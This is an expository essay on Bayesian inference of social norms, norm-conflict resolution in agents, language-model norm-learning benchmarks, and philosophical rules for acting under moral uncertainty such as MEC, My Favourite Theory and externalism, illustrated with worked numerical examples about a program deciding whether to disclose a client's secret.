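Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a traveller in a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner cross the room to return a tray. From this one action, the traveller can't tell whether the diner likes returning trays or is following a norm. Tan and Ong propose that people distinguish between these explanations by treating desires as individual and norms as constraints shared by everyone in the setting. If many people with different desires all do the same inconvenient thing, a norm becomes the better explanation.

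Suppose, in a variant of the confidentiality case, that a computer program starts work as an adviser at a firm. It has a credence of 0.2 that the firm has a norm of asking for a client's consent before disclosing anything. Half of the human advisers always ask because they want to, whether or not there is a norm. The other half never ask if there is no norm, and ask 80 per cent of the time if there is one. The probability that a randomly chosen adviser asks is therefore 0.5 without the norm and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 with it. Each time the program sees a different adviser ask, its odds on the norm rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Five such observations raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.8⁵, or about 4.7, which is a credence of about 0.83.

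It matters that these are five different people. If one adviser asks five times, she may simply want to ask. The probability that she asks five times is 0.5 without the norm and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66, with it, so the program's credence in the norm rises only to 0.25. But if the program knows that an adviser would rather not ask, seeing her ask once is conclusive evidence of the norm, because reluctant advisers in this example never ask without one.

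Reactions to violations are also evidence of a norm. Suppose a sixth adviser discloses a secret without asking. The probability of this is 0.1 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the program's credence in the norm falls from 0.83 to 0.49. A colleague then reprimands him. If the probability of a reprimand is 0.5 with the norm and 0.05 without it, the credence rises to 0.90, which is higher than it was before the violation.

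Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in this way by showing two illustrated stories to 200 US participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey sees this and may ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street and Darcy may object. For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm, the desires and the actions were, and Tan and Ong used these estimates to set the numbers in their models. Others judged how likely the norm and the desires were after the characters had acted. This second group's confidence in the norm fell after the violation and rose again after the objection, as the models predicted.

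The models differ in how norms lead to action. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgements:

| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect actions both directly and through desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
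| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first model, which has the highest average. It also fits the participants' view that a norm both changes what people want and changes what they do even when their desires stay the same. But in the tray story it does no better than the model that leaves norms out, so the evidence that people need both explanations comes mostly from the littering story. Many participants were also sure of both norms before anyone had acted, so compliance could hardly make them more confident. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a setting unfamiliar to participants.

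### Learning many rules at once

According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), computer scientists had already applied Bayesian hypothesis testing to single norms. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, extend the approach to many candidate rules. In a Markov game, several agents act at the same time, their actions change the state of a shared world, and each agent collects its own reward. Oldenburg and Tan add norms, rules that classify an agent's behaviour as compliant or not. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain effect, such as stepping onto an apple on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, a cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps.

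The learner starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a credence of 0.05. It assumes that the other agents know the norms and plan to comply with them while pursuing their own rewards. For each candidate norm ν, it calculates how valuable each action a would be to another agent in the current state s if ν were the only norm. This value, Q, includes the cost of breaking ν. The learner then assumes that the agent usually, but not always, picks a valuable action:

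P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) given ν)

When the other agent acts, the learner uses this likelihood to update its credence in ν by Bayes' rule. It updates each candidate norm separately because 68 norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, too many to check.

The learner can then weigh the norms against its reward. It subtracts from the reward of an action the expected cost of the violations:

Adjusted reward = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν)

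The sum runs over the norms that the action would break, and C(ν) is the cost of breaking ν. As in MEC, the learner multiplies a credence by a stake. If breaking the firm's norm costs 10, the expected cost at a credence of 0.83 is about 8.3, and the program should break the norm only if doing so earns more than that in extra reward. Suppose its reward counts only the help that the third party gets, which is 10 for disclosing and 6 for asking. Disclosing earns 4 more than asking, so the program should disclose if its credence in the norm is below 0.4. It would disclose at its initial credence of 0.2, but seeing two advisers ask raises its credence to 0.45, so it should then ask too.

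In their experiments, Oldenburg and Tan replace this calculation with simpler rules. Under thresholding, an agent complies with every norm with a credence of at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. Under sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its credences, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again. At a credence of 0.83, a program using thresholding would break a confidence for the smallest gain. After three more compliant acts, its credence would be 0.96, and it would refuse any gain below 10. A program using sampling would ignore the norm in 17 per cent of its draws, however little it stood to gain. Oldenburg and Tan think thresholding may suit cases where violations are serious. But a fixed threshold of 0.95 seems least suitable there, because the worse a violation would be, the less sure an agent needs to be of the norm before complying.

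### How well the learner does

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated world adapted from DeepMind's Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. Agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms about apples, cleaning and payment. After 300 steps it had adopted, on average, 83 per cent of the norms in force. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian learner, since it began with a short list of candidate norms, a good model of the world and a full view of everyone's actions.

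The learner also adopted many norms that did not exist. Only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted by the end were in force, down from 47 per cent a quarter of the way through. Some of the errors came from coincidences. For example, the agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, and it inferred a norm against moving at such times.

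Other errors came from updating each norm separately. Suppose two similar rules each have a prior probability of 0.05, and the observed behaviour is 100 times as likely if at least one holds as it is if neither does. Separate updates raise the probability of each rule to 0.84, which implies a probability of 0.71 that both hold. A joint update gives each rule a probability of 0.47 and both together 0.02, because one rule is enough to explain the behaviour.

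The learner also missed some real norms. Its credence that farmers were obliged to pay cleaners reached only 0.4 on average, probably because a farmer had to chase a cleaner around to pay, and to an observer, a failed attempt to meet an obligation looks much like having no obligation.

In another experiment, old agents died and novices replaced them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to die out even when agents lived for 600. This was partly because novices had few agents in the same role to learn from. Sampling probably made it worse, since an agent would abandon a task halfway through if its next sample left out the obligation. Three agents that started with no established norms still converged on shared ones without punishing each other. Many of these norms were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing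 east.

Current language models have difficulty with this kind of inference. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed models in simulated cafés and shops with a hidden, arbitrary norm, where a red cross briefly marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps, each model had to complete new tasks without a violation. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding 55.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time, or 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm.

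The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a norm against moving within a distance of six of someone from another group, and it kept this hypothesis while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. A Bayesian who knew that every violation is penalised would have dropped the hypothesis after the first unpenalised move. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, which raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent at best but left it almost as unresponsive to other agents' behaviour as before.

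Models may also copy too much. In Wynn, Satija and colleagues' *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer gets help with hard questions only if its messages follow a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. When the other agents also had irrelevant habits, the newcomer copied those too, even when penalised for it. Li and colleagues found less of this, as GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an added habit for the norm. But they added habits only for eight norms that the model had already mastered. Their red crosses also identified the offender immediately, whereas Wynn and colleagues' newcomer received only an unexplained refusal.

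### When norms conflict with each other

An agent that knows the norms may still be unable to obey them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, study this problem using a Markov decision process, which models one agent's choices over time with states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. They write each norm in a logic that can express "always" and "until", and give it a weight. At each step the agent may suspend a norm and take a penalty equal to its weight. The agent looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

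Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting people get hurt 40,000. Penalties shrink by 1 per cent with each step into the future. If the robot finds a puddle that could damage it, waiting three steps for the puddle to dry carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, so it waits. If it finds broken glass, a person has a 0.125 chance at each step of walking in and getting hurt. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the penalty of 200 for damaging itself.

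In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when it arrives. Warning them and then leaving the glass there forever costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96. This is less than the 200 for damaging itself, so the robot interrupts the call. If costs shrank by 0.5 per cent per step instead of 1 per cent, the permanently dirty room alone would cost 200, and the robot would damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

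Reward has a smaller role here than in the firm example. Kasenberg and Scheutz let it decide only among the actions that the norms leave open, so no reward is large enough to justify a violation. Their robot also treats its norms as certain. A robot that was uncertain could multiply each norm's weight by its credence in that norm. Computing time is also an obstacle, because n norms can be kept or suspended in 2ⁿ combinations at every step.

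An agent could learn the weights by watching what others do when norms conflict, so the designer wouldn't have to supply them. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a three-by-three grid in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018). The demonstrator starts in the bottom-left corner and has one norm to stay in the top-left cell and another to avoid the cell in between. Its moves sometimes go astray, so passing near the cell it should avoid is also risky. The algorithm searches for the weights that would make norm-following behaviour most similar to the observed behaviour.

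| Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Goes through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| Goes round the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

The learned weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly in the first three cases but not in the fourth, where the algorithm put some weight on avoiding the good cell, a norm the demonstrator did not have. Even a perfect match leaves the weights uncertain, because the demonstrator goes through the centre whenever the bad cell matters between 1.82 and 9.5 times as much as the good one. The algorithm settled on a ratio of about 2.1, although the true ratio was 3. In a new layout where the best route changes at a ratio of 2.5, the learner would go the wrong way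 without any warning. A Bayesian learner would keep a distribution over the whole range, and so could recognise when another demonstration would be useful. These choices are better evidence about weights than the professor's disciplinary records were, though they show only how much the norms matter to the person choosing.

More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with demonstrators who share constraints but have different preferences. Its algorithm alternates between estimating which type of demonstrator produced each path and updating its estimates of the preferences and constraints. A single visit by any demonstrator rules out a state as a possible constraint, which suits physical dangers better than social norms, since people sometimes break norms. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic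 Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, have an agent learn from demonstrations which actions are obligatory, then speed up its learning by forcing it to take them.

Inferred constraints may also differ from the ones the demonstrators had in mind. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), algorithms that learn from safe demonstrations recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. For example, a careful driver avoids both a cliff edge and any speed at which she could no longer stop before reaching it. An algorithm that infers its speed limits from her driving may be too cautious in a car with better brakes and not cautious enough in a car with worse ones.

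### From prevailing norms to correct ones

None of these methods reveals whether a norm is right. The program has a credence of 0.83 that people at the firm follow or enforce a norm of asking. To conclude that advisers ought to ask, it also needs the premise that communities are more likely to have a norm if the norm is right.

A pair of likelihoods can express the premise. The human adviser has a credence of 0.4 in the duty theory, D. Suppose the firm would have the norm with probability 0.26 if D is true and 0.16 if the welfare theory, W, is true. Weighted by the adviser's credences, these average to the prior of 0.2. Learning for certain that the norm exists then raises the adviser's credence in D to 0.4 × 0.26 / 0.2 = 0.52. If both probabilities are 0.2, the credence stays at 0.4, however many colleagues comply.

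There is a good case for the premise. Some norms are binding largely because people follow them. Driving on the left is better than driving on the right only where other drivers do the same. Similarly, clients of a firm that always asks may have confided in it for that reason. Norms may also preserve what earlier generations learned. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that no human community can exist without norms and that many have died out with poor ones. If bad norms tend to disappear with the communities that hold them, the surviving norms should be better than chance. The five norms in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation increased the agents' total reward and kept more of the apple fields alive. Finally, a newcomer with untested moral judgement may do more harm by trusting it than by conforming. These arguments give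 a newcomer a strong reason to comply by default, but they are weaker evidence that the norms are correct.

Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. If so, a norm may be about equally likely to exist whether or not it is right, and its existence would then be little evidence that it is right. Oldenburg and Tan chose the five norms in their simulation, and when the agents developed their own, many were useless. They add that agents who are averse to norm violations as such can help to stabilise inefficient or even harmful norms. A community can also last for centuries by exploiting outsiders or enslaving some of its own members, so survival is a poor test of rightness.

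Widespread compliance is weaker evidence that a norm is right than it looks, since people often comply only because others do. Once the program starts asking for consent, the next newcomer will count it as one more adviser who follows the norm, although it asks only because other advisers do. This makes the newcomer's belief that the norm exists more accurate, but it isn't further evidence that the norm is right.

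*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) avoids the gap by definition, calling behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it. This definition is reasonable for studying how norms spread, but someone whose neighbours punish anyone who shelters a runaway slave can know exactly what is normative in this sense and still ask whether to obey.

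In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), agents infer shared norms from behaviour and then adjust their credence in each norm according to how well it seems to work. But an ineffective norm can still be in force, so an agent that lowers its credence in one may fail to anticipate what its colleagues will do.

It is clearer to separate the program's credence that the norm exists, 0.83, from its credence that the norm is right if it exists. Suppose the second credence is 0.5, and the loss of 10 is a moral loss that arises only if the norm exists and is right. The expected loss from disclosing without consent is then 0.83 × 0.5 × 10, or about 4.2. This is just above the 4 points the program would gain, so it should still ask. If the second credence were 0.4, the expected loss would fall to 3.3 and the program should disclose, unless a reprimand or the loss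 of the client's trust would add at least another 0.7.

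## Acting on one theory, or on what is in fact right

MEC and the program at the firm both weight stakes by credence. Some philosophers think a morally uncertain person should instead act only on the theory she finds most plausible. Others think her credences in moral theories don't affect what she ought to do.

### My Favourite Theory

In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the moral theory in which one has the highest credence. Gustafsson later changed his mind, but in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) he still thinks the rule captures how many people deal with moral doubt. These people call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians, and they try to live by the theory they have picked.

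In the confidentiality case, the adviser has a credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory, W, and 0.4 in the duty theory, D, so under the rule the adviser should disclose the secret. Asking for the client's consent first is never the right choice under this rule, because it is not the best option on either theory. An adviser with a credence of 0.51 in W should disclose and one with 0.49 should stay silent, although under MEC both should ask.

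Critics usually object that My Favourite Theory ignores how much more the adviser stands to lose by disclosing if D is true than to gain if W is true. Defenders reply that this comparison assumes a shared scale, and moral theories typically don't specify how to convert their units into those of their rivals. If no conversion rate is better than any other, it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on D than on W. My Favourite Theory needs no conversion rate, and people can use it even if their favourite theory only ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another.

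The rule also lets a person act on a coherent moral view. An adviser who discloses can explain why, according to W, the third party's welfare outweighs everything else, whereas one who asks first has chosen an option that a committed believer in either theory would reject.

### How to count theories

The rule's verdicts depend on what counts as one theory. Suppose the adviser divides W into a version on which welfare is pleasure and a version on which it is getting what one wants, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both versions score the options exactly as W did. D, at 0.4, now has the highest credence, so under the rule the adviser should stay silent, despite having learned nothing new about the case. Under MEC the division makes no difference, because disclosure still scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6.

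Gustafsson and Torpman answered with a principle for counting theories. A person should treat two theories as versions of one theory if and only if she is certain that she will never face a choice in which they prescribe different things. What gives people pleasure often differs from what they want, for example when someone wants to hear an unpleasant truth. The adviser will probably face such a choice, so the two versions count as separate theories and the adviser should stay silent. The principle settles the matter, but it favours a theory that the adviser thinks is probably false and rejects an option that the adviser thinks is probably best.

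William MacAskill has proposed a more extreme counterexample. Someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she doesn't know how much more. Her credence is spread over many versions, each of which she thinks is less likely than utilitarianism. If every version favours one option and utilitarianism favours another, acting on the single theory she thinks most likely means following utilitarianism, which she is nearly sure is wrong.

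Gustafsson thinks this objection fails on either reading. It may rest on the rule that people should do what is most likely to be right, but that rule has worse problems of its own. Or it may depend on the versions of prioritarianism belonging together, in which case there is a correct way to group theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. This is a fair reply to the charge that any grouping must be arbitrary. But it doesn't show which grouping is correct, and without knowing that, the adviser still can't tell whether to disclose.

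The principle that Gustafsson and Torpman did supply also makes today's decision depend on which choices the adviser expects to face later, and it is hard to see why those should matter. Suppose the adviser is about to retire and is certain never to face a choice on which the two versions of W disagree. The versions then count as one theory with a credence of 0.6, and the adviser should disclose the secret. If the adviser postpones retirement and expects such a choice next year, the versions count as two theories, and the adviser should keep the secret.

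Tarsney has suggested a coarser version of the rule, in which a person first groups the theories whose contents can be compared and then follows the most plausible group. The two versions of W would presumably form one group, since they score the options alike, and the adviser would disclose. This removes the oddity in this case, but only by comparing theories, which the original rule was meant to avoid.

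### The option most likely to be right

My Favourite Option is the rule that one should choose the option with the highest probability of being right. It is close to the principle by which Lockhart's diner orders tofu. It often agrees with My Favourite Theory, but it adds up the credence of all the theories that favour an option, so dividing a theory need not change its verdict:

| Rule | W undivided, at 0.6 | W divided into two versions, at 0.3 each |
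|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Disclose | Stay silent |
| My Favourite Option | Disclose | Disclose |
| MEC | Ask | Ask |

My Favourite Option depends instead on how one counts options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose the adviser could disclose in person or by letter, and each version of W slightly favours a different method. Each method then has a 0.3 probability of being right, while silence has a 0.4 probability, so under My Favourite Option the adviser should stay silent.

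The rule can also lead a person in a circle. Suppose she has a credence of 0.34 in a theory that ranks three options in the order x, y, z, a credence of 0.33 in a theory with the order y, z, x, and a credence of 0.33 in a theory with the order z, x, y. Comparing the options two at a time, she thinks x is probably better than y, y is probably better than z, and z is probably better than x. She plans to do x but can switch, and each switch makes things slightly worse morally on every theory, though by too little to affect any of these rankings. She switches from x to z, then from z to y, and then from y back to x. She ends up with her original option after three switches, which is worse on every theory than never having switched. If she had followed her favourite theory, she would have stayed with x.

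### Plans that are worse on every theory

My Favourite Theory had seemed to have the advantage of resisting such cycles, but Gustafsson now rejects it because he has found a related problem. In his example, a person has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to, say, 0.6, but she doesn't know which. Afterwards she will choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the argument supported and 1 on the other. If she follows her favourite theory, she will take the risky option whichever theory the argument supports.

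Suppose the first theory is true. The argument will support it with probability 0.6, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always taking the safe option would be worth 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same. She can therefore know in advance that her plan has a lower expected value than always taking the safe option, whichever theory is true. Each comparison uses only one theory's values, so a defender of the rule can't dismiss the result by denying that theories share a scale.

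It may seem contrived that her later options depend on what she reads. Gustafsson constructs a longer example without this feature, and the confidentiality case can also be adapted to avoid it. Suppose the adviser is evenly divided between W and D and consults a source that identifies the true theory 55 per cent of the time. A verdict for W makes W the favourite, so the adviser discloses, and a verdict for D leads to silence. If W is true, this plan has an expected score of 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 0. If D is true, its expected score is 0.45 × (−30) + 0.55 × 0. The adviser would do better on both theories by asking the client regardless of the verdict:

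| Plan | Expected score if W is true | Expected score if D is true |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite theory after the verdict | 5.5 | −13.5 |
| Ask the client whatever the verdict | 6 | −2 |

A defender of My Favourite Theory could tell the adviser to choose a plan before consulting the source and stick to it. The best plan on W is to disclose whatever the verdict, and on D it is to stay silent whatever the verdict, so the theory would no longer permit the plan that is worse on both. Gustafsson objects that the adviser would then have to ignore moral evidence. He also sees no reason why a plan's value at one earlier moment should determine what a person does later.

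Gustafsson draws a broader conclusion about My Favourite Option and other rules that avoid comparing theories. Without such comparisons, a person making a single choice between two options knows only that two theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible. A conscientious person then seems to have no alternative but to follow the more credible one, and a series of such choices can add up to a plan that is worse on every theory. MEC avoids this as long as the person keeps the same conversion rate between theories throughout. Gustafsson still thinks any such rate is arbitrary, but he concludes that MEC might be the best approach available. He leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, but this would be of little help to someone who doesn't know which theory to be certain of.

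### Externalism

Externalists reject both MEC and My Favourite Theory. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, holds that what a person should do is independent of what she thinks she should do, and largely independent of what her evidence suggests about morality. On this view, the adviser's credence of 0.6 in W does not affect whether the adviser ought to disclose.

Weatherson treats factual doubt differently from moral doubt. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is fairly sure contains sweetener, but it may contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is nearly certain that it is permissible. In both examples the more probable view is in fact true. Weatherson thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, because she would be endangering people, but that Martha does nothing wrong if she eats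 meat. He admits that this view is not particularly intuitive.

One of his arguments is against a simple principle that implies Martha acts wrongly: it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of this principle and knows her own mind. She knows that she has some doubt about steak and none about tofu, so she can deduce that eating steak is wrong. But then she should be certain that it is wrong, not nearly certain that it is permissible. The principle therefore makes it incoherent for its believers to be unsure about eating meat, even though doubt about such a hard question is reasonable.

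Defenders of hedging can avoid this result by using two senses of "wrong". Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, distinguishes what a person objectively should do, which depends on the true moral view, from what she subjectively should do, which depends on how probable the various views are. Martha can be unsure whether eating steak is objectively wrong and still conclude that she subjectively should not eat it. Sepielli also rejects the principle that Weatherson attacks, because it does not depend on how wrong an option might be. The principle is also inconsistent with MEC, which may permit Martha to eat the steak if her doubt is small enough and she has enough to gain.

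Weatherson expects people to propose replacements for the principle, and he declines to refute them one by one. Instead, he attacks the analogy between Carla and Martha, because he thinks it leads people to look for such a principle.

### Ignorance and blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman bases an argument for externalism on the nature of excuses. If what a person ought to do depended on her moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse her when she acted wrongly. Harman thinks such ignorance is no excuse, and that someone who commits an atrocity in the sincere belief that it is right is still to blame.

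Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, agrees that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very confident in his moral views. But Sepielli thinks this counts only against rules that use whatever credences a person has. He prefers rules that use what he calls epistemic probabilities. Someone who says "there is a 70 per cent chance that she will win the election" expresses a credence without reporting it, and the claim can be mistaken even if the speaker is sincere. If moral probabilities work like this, the Nazi was wrong about them, so a rule based on them would not excuse him.

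Sepielli acknowledges a difficulty with this proposal. Relative to all the facts, every true claim has a probability of 1, so an epistemic probability has to leave some facts out. The probability of an election result can leave out future events. But moral truths have no dates, and if people can discover all of them by reflection, none seems harder to reach than the rest. Sepielli suggests that some moral knowledge may be harder to acquire than the rest, but he doesn't develop the idea. If no moral truths were harder to know than others, the true theory would have a probability of 1, and hedging by epistemic probability would lead to the same choices as externalism.

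A different reply separates blame from guidance. Suppose D is true, and an adviser who, after careful thought, is 95 per cent sure of W discloses the secret. MEC implies that this was the rational choice given the adviser's credences, but the client may still have grounds for resentment. To get from the claim about blame to externalism, Harman needs the premise that people are never to blame for doing what they subjectively ought to do. A defender of hedging can reject that premise, but doing so weakens the link between "ought" and blame that makes recklessness seem blameworthy.

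### Caring about rightness as such

Weatherson also objects to the motive that he thinks hedging requires. Suppose Martha turns down the steak even though she doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner. Weatherson concludes that she must care about morality as such, which he thinks is a bad motive. He borrows the point from the philosopher Michael Smith, who argued that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their children and friends. Someone whose only basic concern is to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, has what Smith calls a moral fetish.

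Sepielli replies that Martha can be moved by the cow's suffering itself. Her credence that it matters can give her some motivation to prevent it, though less than certainty would. People often act on uncertain beliefs in this way. Someone may drive to a shop she thinks might be open, without any special desire to do whatever would be best if the shop were open. Sepielli adds that Smith himself came to hold that the force of a moral judgement depends on how important the matter seems and how confident the person is. On that account, acting on an uncertain judgement is no more fetishistic than acting on a certain one.

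If someone asked Martha why she refused the steak, she might well say that eating it could turn out to be very wrong. Sepielli's explanation is that she says this to avoid claiming more than she believes, rather than out of a concern with wrongness. If she had answered "because of the cow", her listener would have taken her to be sure that the cow's interests are a reason to refuse.

The objection is weaker still when a person is sure that several things matter but unsure only about how to weigh them. Sepielli mentions a medical review board that values both patients' autonomy and their welfare. Similarly, an adviser who asks for consent may simply care about the client's trust and the third party's welfare.

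*Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* also replies to the objection, which it traces to a theory of moral worth on which an act deserves credit only if the agent is responding to moral reasons. It argues that people in non-ideal circumstances, such as moral uncertainty, can have moral reasons to hedge. A person who hedges may then be responding to moral reasons, so the theory does not support the objection.

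Even if hedgers had a bad motive, it is unclear why that would make the advice to hedge false. A politician who keeps a promise only to win votes still ought to keep it. Sepielli argues that Weatherson needs a link between the quality of a motive and the truth of a norm, and denies that there is one.

### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

An adviser who is unsure about W and D may also be unsure about MEC. Suppose the adviser has a credence of 0.7 in MEC, which recommends asking, and 0.3 in My Favourite Theory, which recommends disclosure. If moral doubts matter, it seems this one should too, so the adviser needs a rule for choosing between rules. The adviser could doubt that rule as well, and so on without end. Weatherson suggests that this regress defeats the search for rational responses to moral uncertainty.

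The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Sepielli argues that accounting for more of one's uncertainties may be more rational, even if one can never account for them all. Trammell (2021) shows that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rules a person finds credible converge on the same ranking of the options as she moves up the levels. She can then be certain which option is best while remaining unsure which rule is correct.

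At a credence of 0.6 in W, ordinary MEC and the cautious version that gives extra weight to the worse result both recommend asking, so an adviser unsure only between those two would not need a further rule. The regress is a practical problem only when the rules still disagree, as MEC and My Favourite Theory do here.

A defender of MEC could also stop the regress by holding that MEC is simply correct, whether or not the adviser believes it. Externalists will ask why one should not stop a level earlier and hold that W or D is simply correct. But they face a similar question about Carla. Even if she is unsure how much risk to others is acceptable, Weatherson thinks there is a fact about what she should do given her doubts about the bottle. Both sides let some kinds of uncertainty affect what a person ought to do and exclude others. They disagree about whether first-order moral uncertainty should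 count, as doubt about the bottle does, or be excluded, like doubt about the rule for acting under uncertainty.

### Which "ought" is in dispute

Separating the questions removes some of the disagreement. Suppose W is true and the adviser, with a credence of 0.6, asks for consent. Everyone can agree that asking was not objectively the best option and that the adviser hardly deserves blame. The remaining question is whether asking was the rational choice for someone in the adviser's position.

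Tarsney holds an enkratic conception of rationality, on which what a person is rationally required to do depends on her beliefs about how choiceworthy her options are. On this conception, if she is divided between two views of their value, it is rational for her to take both into account. This leaves open which option is in fact right.

Externalists can't reply that they mean only objective rightness. In the objective sense, Carla does nothing wrong by adding the syrup, because the bottle contains sweetener. Weatherson says she acts wrongly, so he is using an "ought" that depends on her factual doubts, though he denies that it also depends on moral doubts. Here he disagrees with Sepielli, who thinks there is an important sense of "should" that depends on both. The externalist position has a drawback in cases like that of the minister and the two experts, where someone who ignores moral doubt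 rejects an option known to be better.

Brian Hedden argues that we don't need an "ought" that depends on moral beliefs, because no adequate rule could govern it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks any such rule would have to compare values across moral theories, which he considers impossible. As stated, the argument seems too strong. The dominance principle, for example, favours Jane's risotto over the foie gras without comparing values across theories. But that principle settles few cases, and Gustafsson's examples make it harder for Hedden's opponents to rely on other rules that avoid such comparisons. If Gustafsson is right about those rules and Hedden is right that comparisons are impossible, every general rule for acting on moral credences is defective. A defender of hedging could still say that a defective rule is better for the adviser than no guidance.

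## Giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence

Under MEC, a theory that assigns large numbers can outweigh a theory with more credence. The adviser has a credence of only 0.4 in the duty theory, D, but its score of −30 puts disclosure last. If nothing makes a point on D equal to a point on the welfare theory, W, that −30 reflects only a choice of units, and it is hard to see why it should determine where disclosure ranks. My Favourite Theory avoids this problem, but only by giving D no influence.

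To avoid both results, some philosophers accept a principle of proportional say, on which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the values it assigns. But Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes sensitivity to stakes and "swamping", in which an improbable theory outweighs all the others, as two aspects of the same thing. A rule that prevents swamping will also sometimes give too little weight to high stakes.

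### Voting by rank

Some moral theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably one of them. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. An agent cannot average over such a theory, so they propose treating moral theories as voters, with each vote weighted by the agent's credence in that theory.

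The voting system they choose is the Borda rule. Each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and the agent adds up the points, weighted by credence:

| Option | Points from W | Points from D | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the secret | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ask the client's consent first | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The adviser should therefore disclose. Asking scores 1 at every credence, so disclosure wins when the credence in W is above 0.5 and silence wins when it is below. The points do not reflect that asking is almost as good as silence on D. MacAskill and colleagues would not use the rule here, because they object to discarding information about the gaps between options, which W and D both measure.

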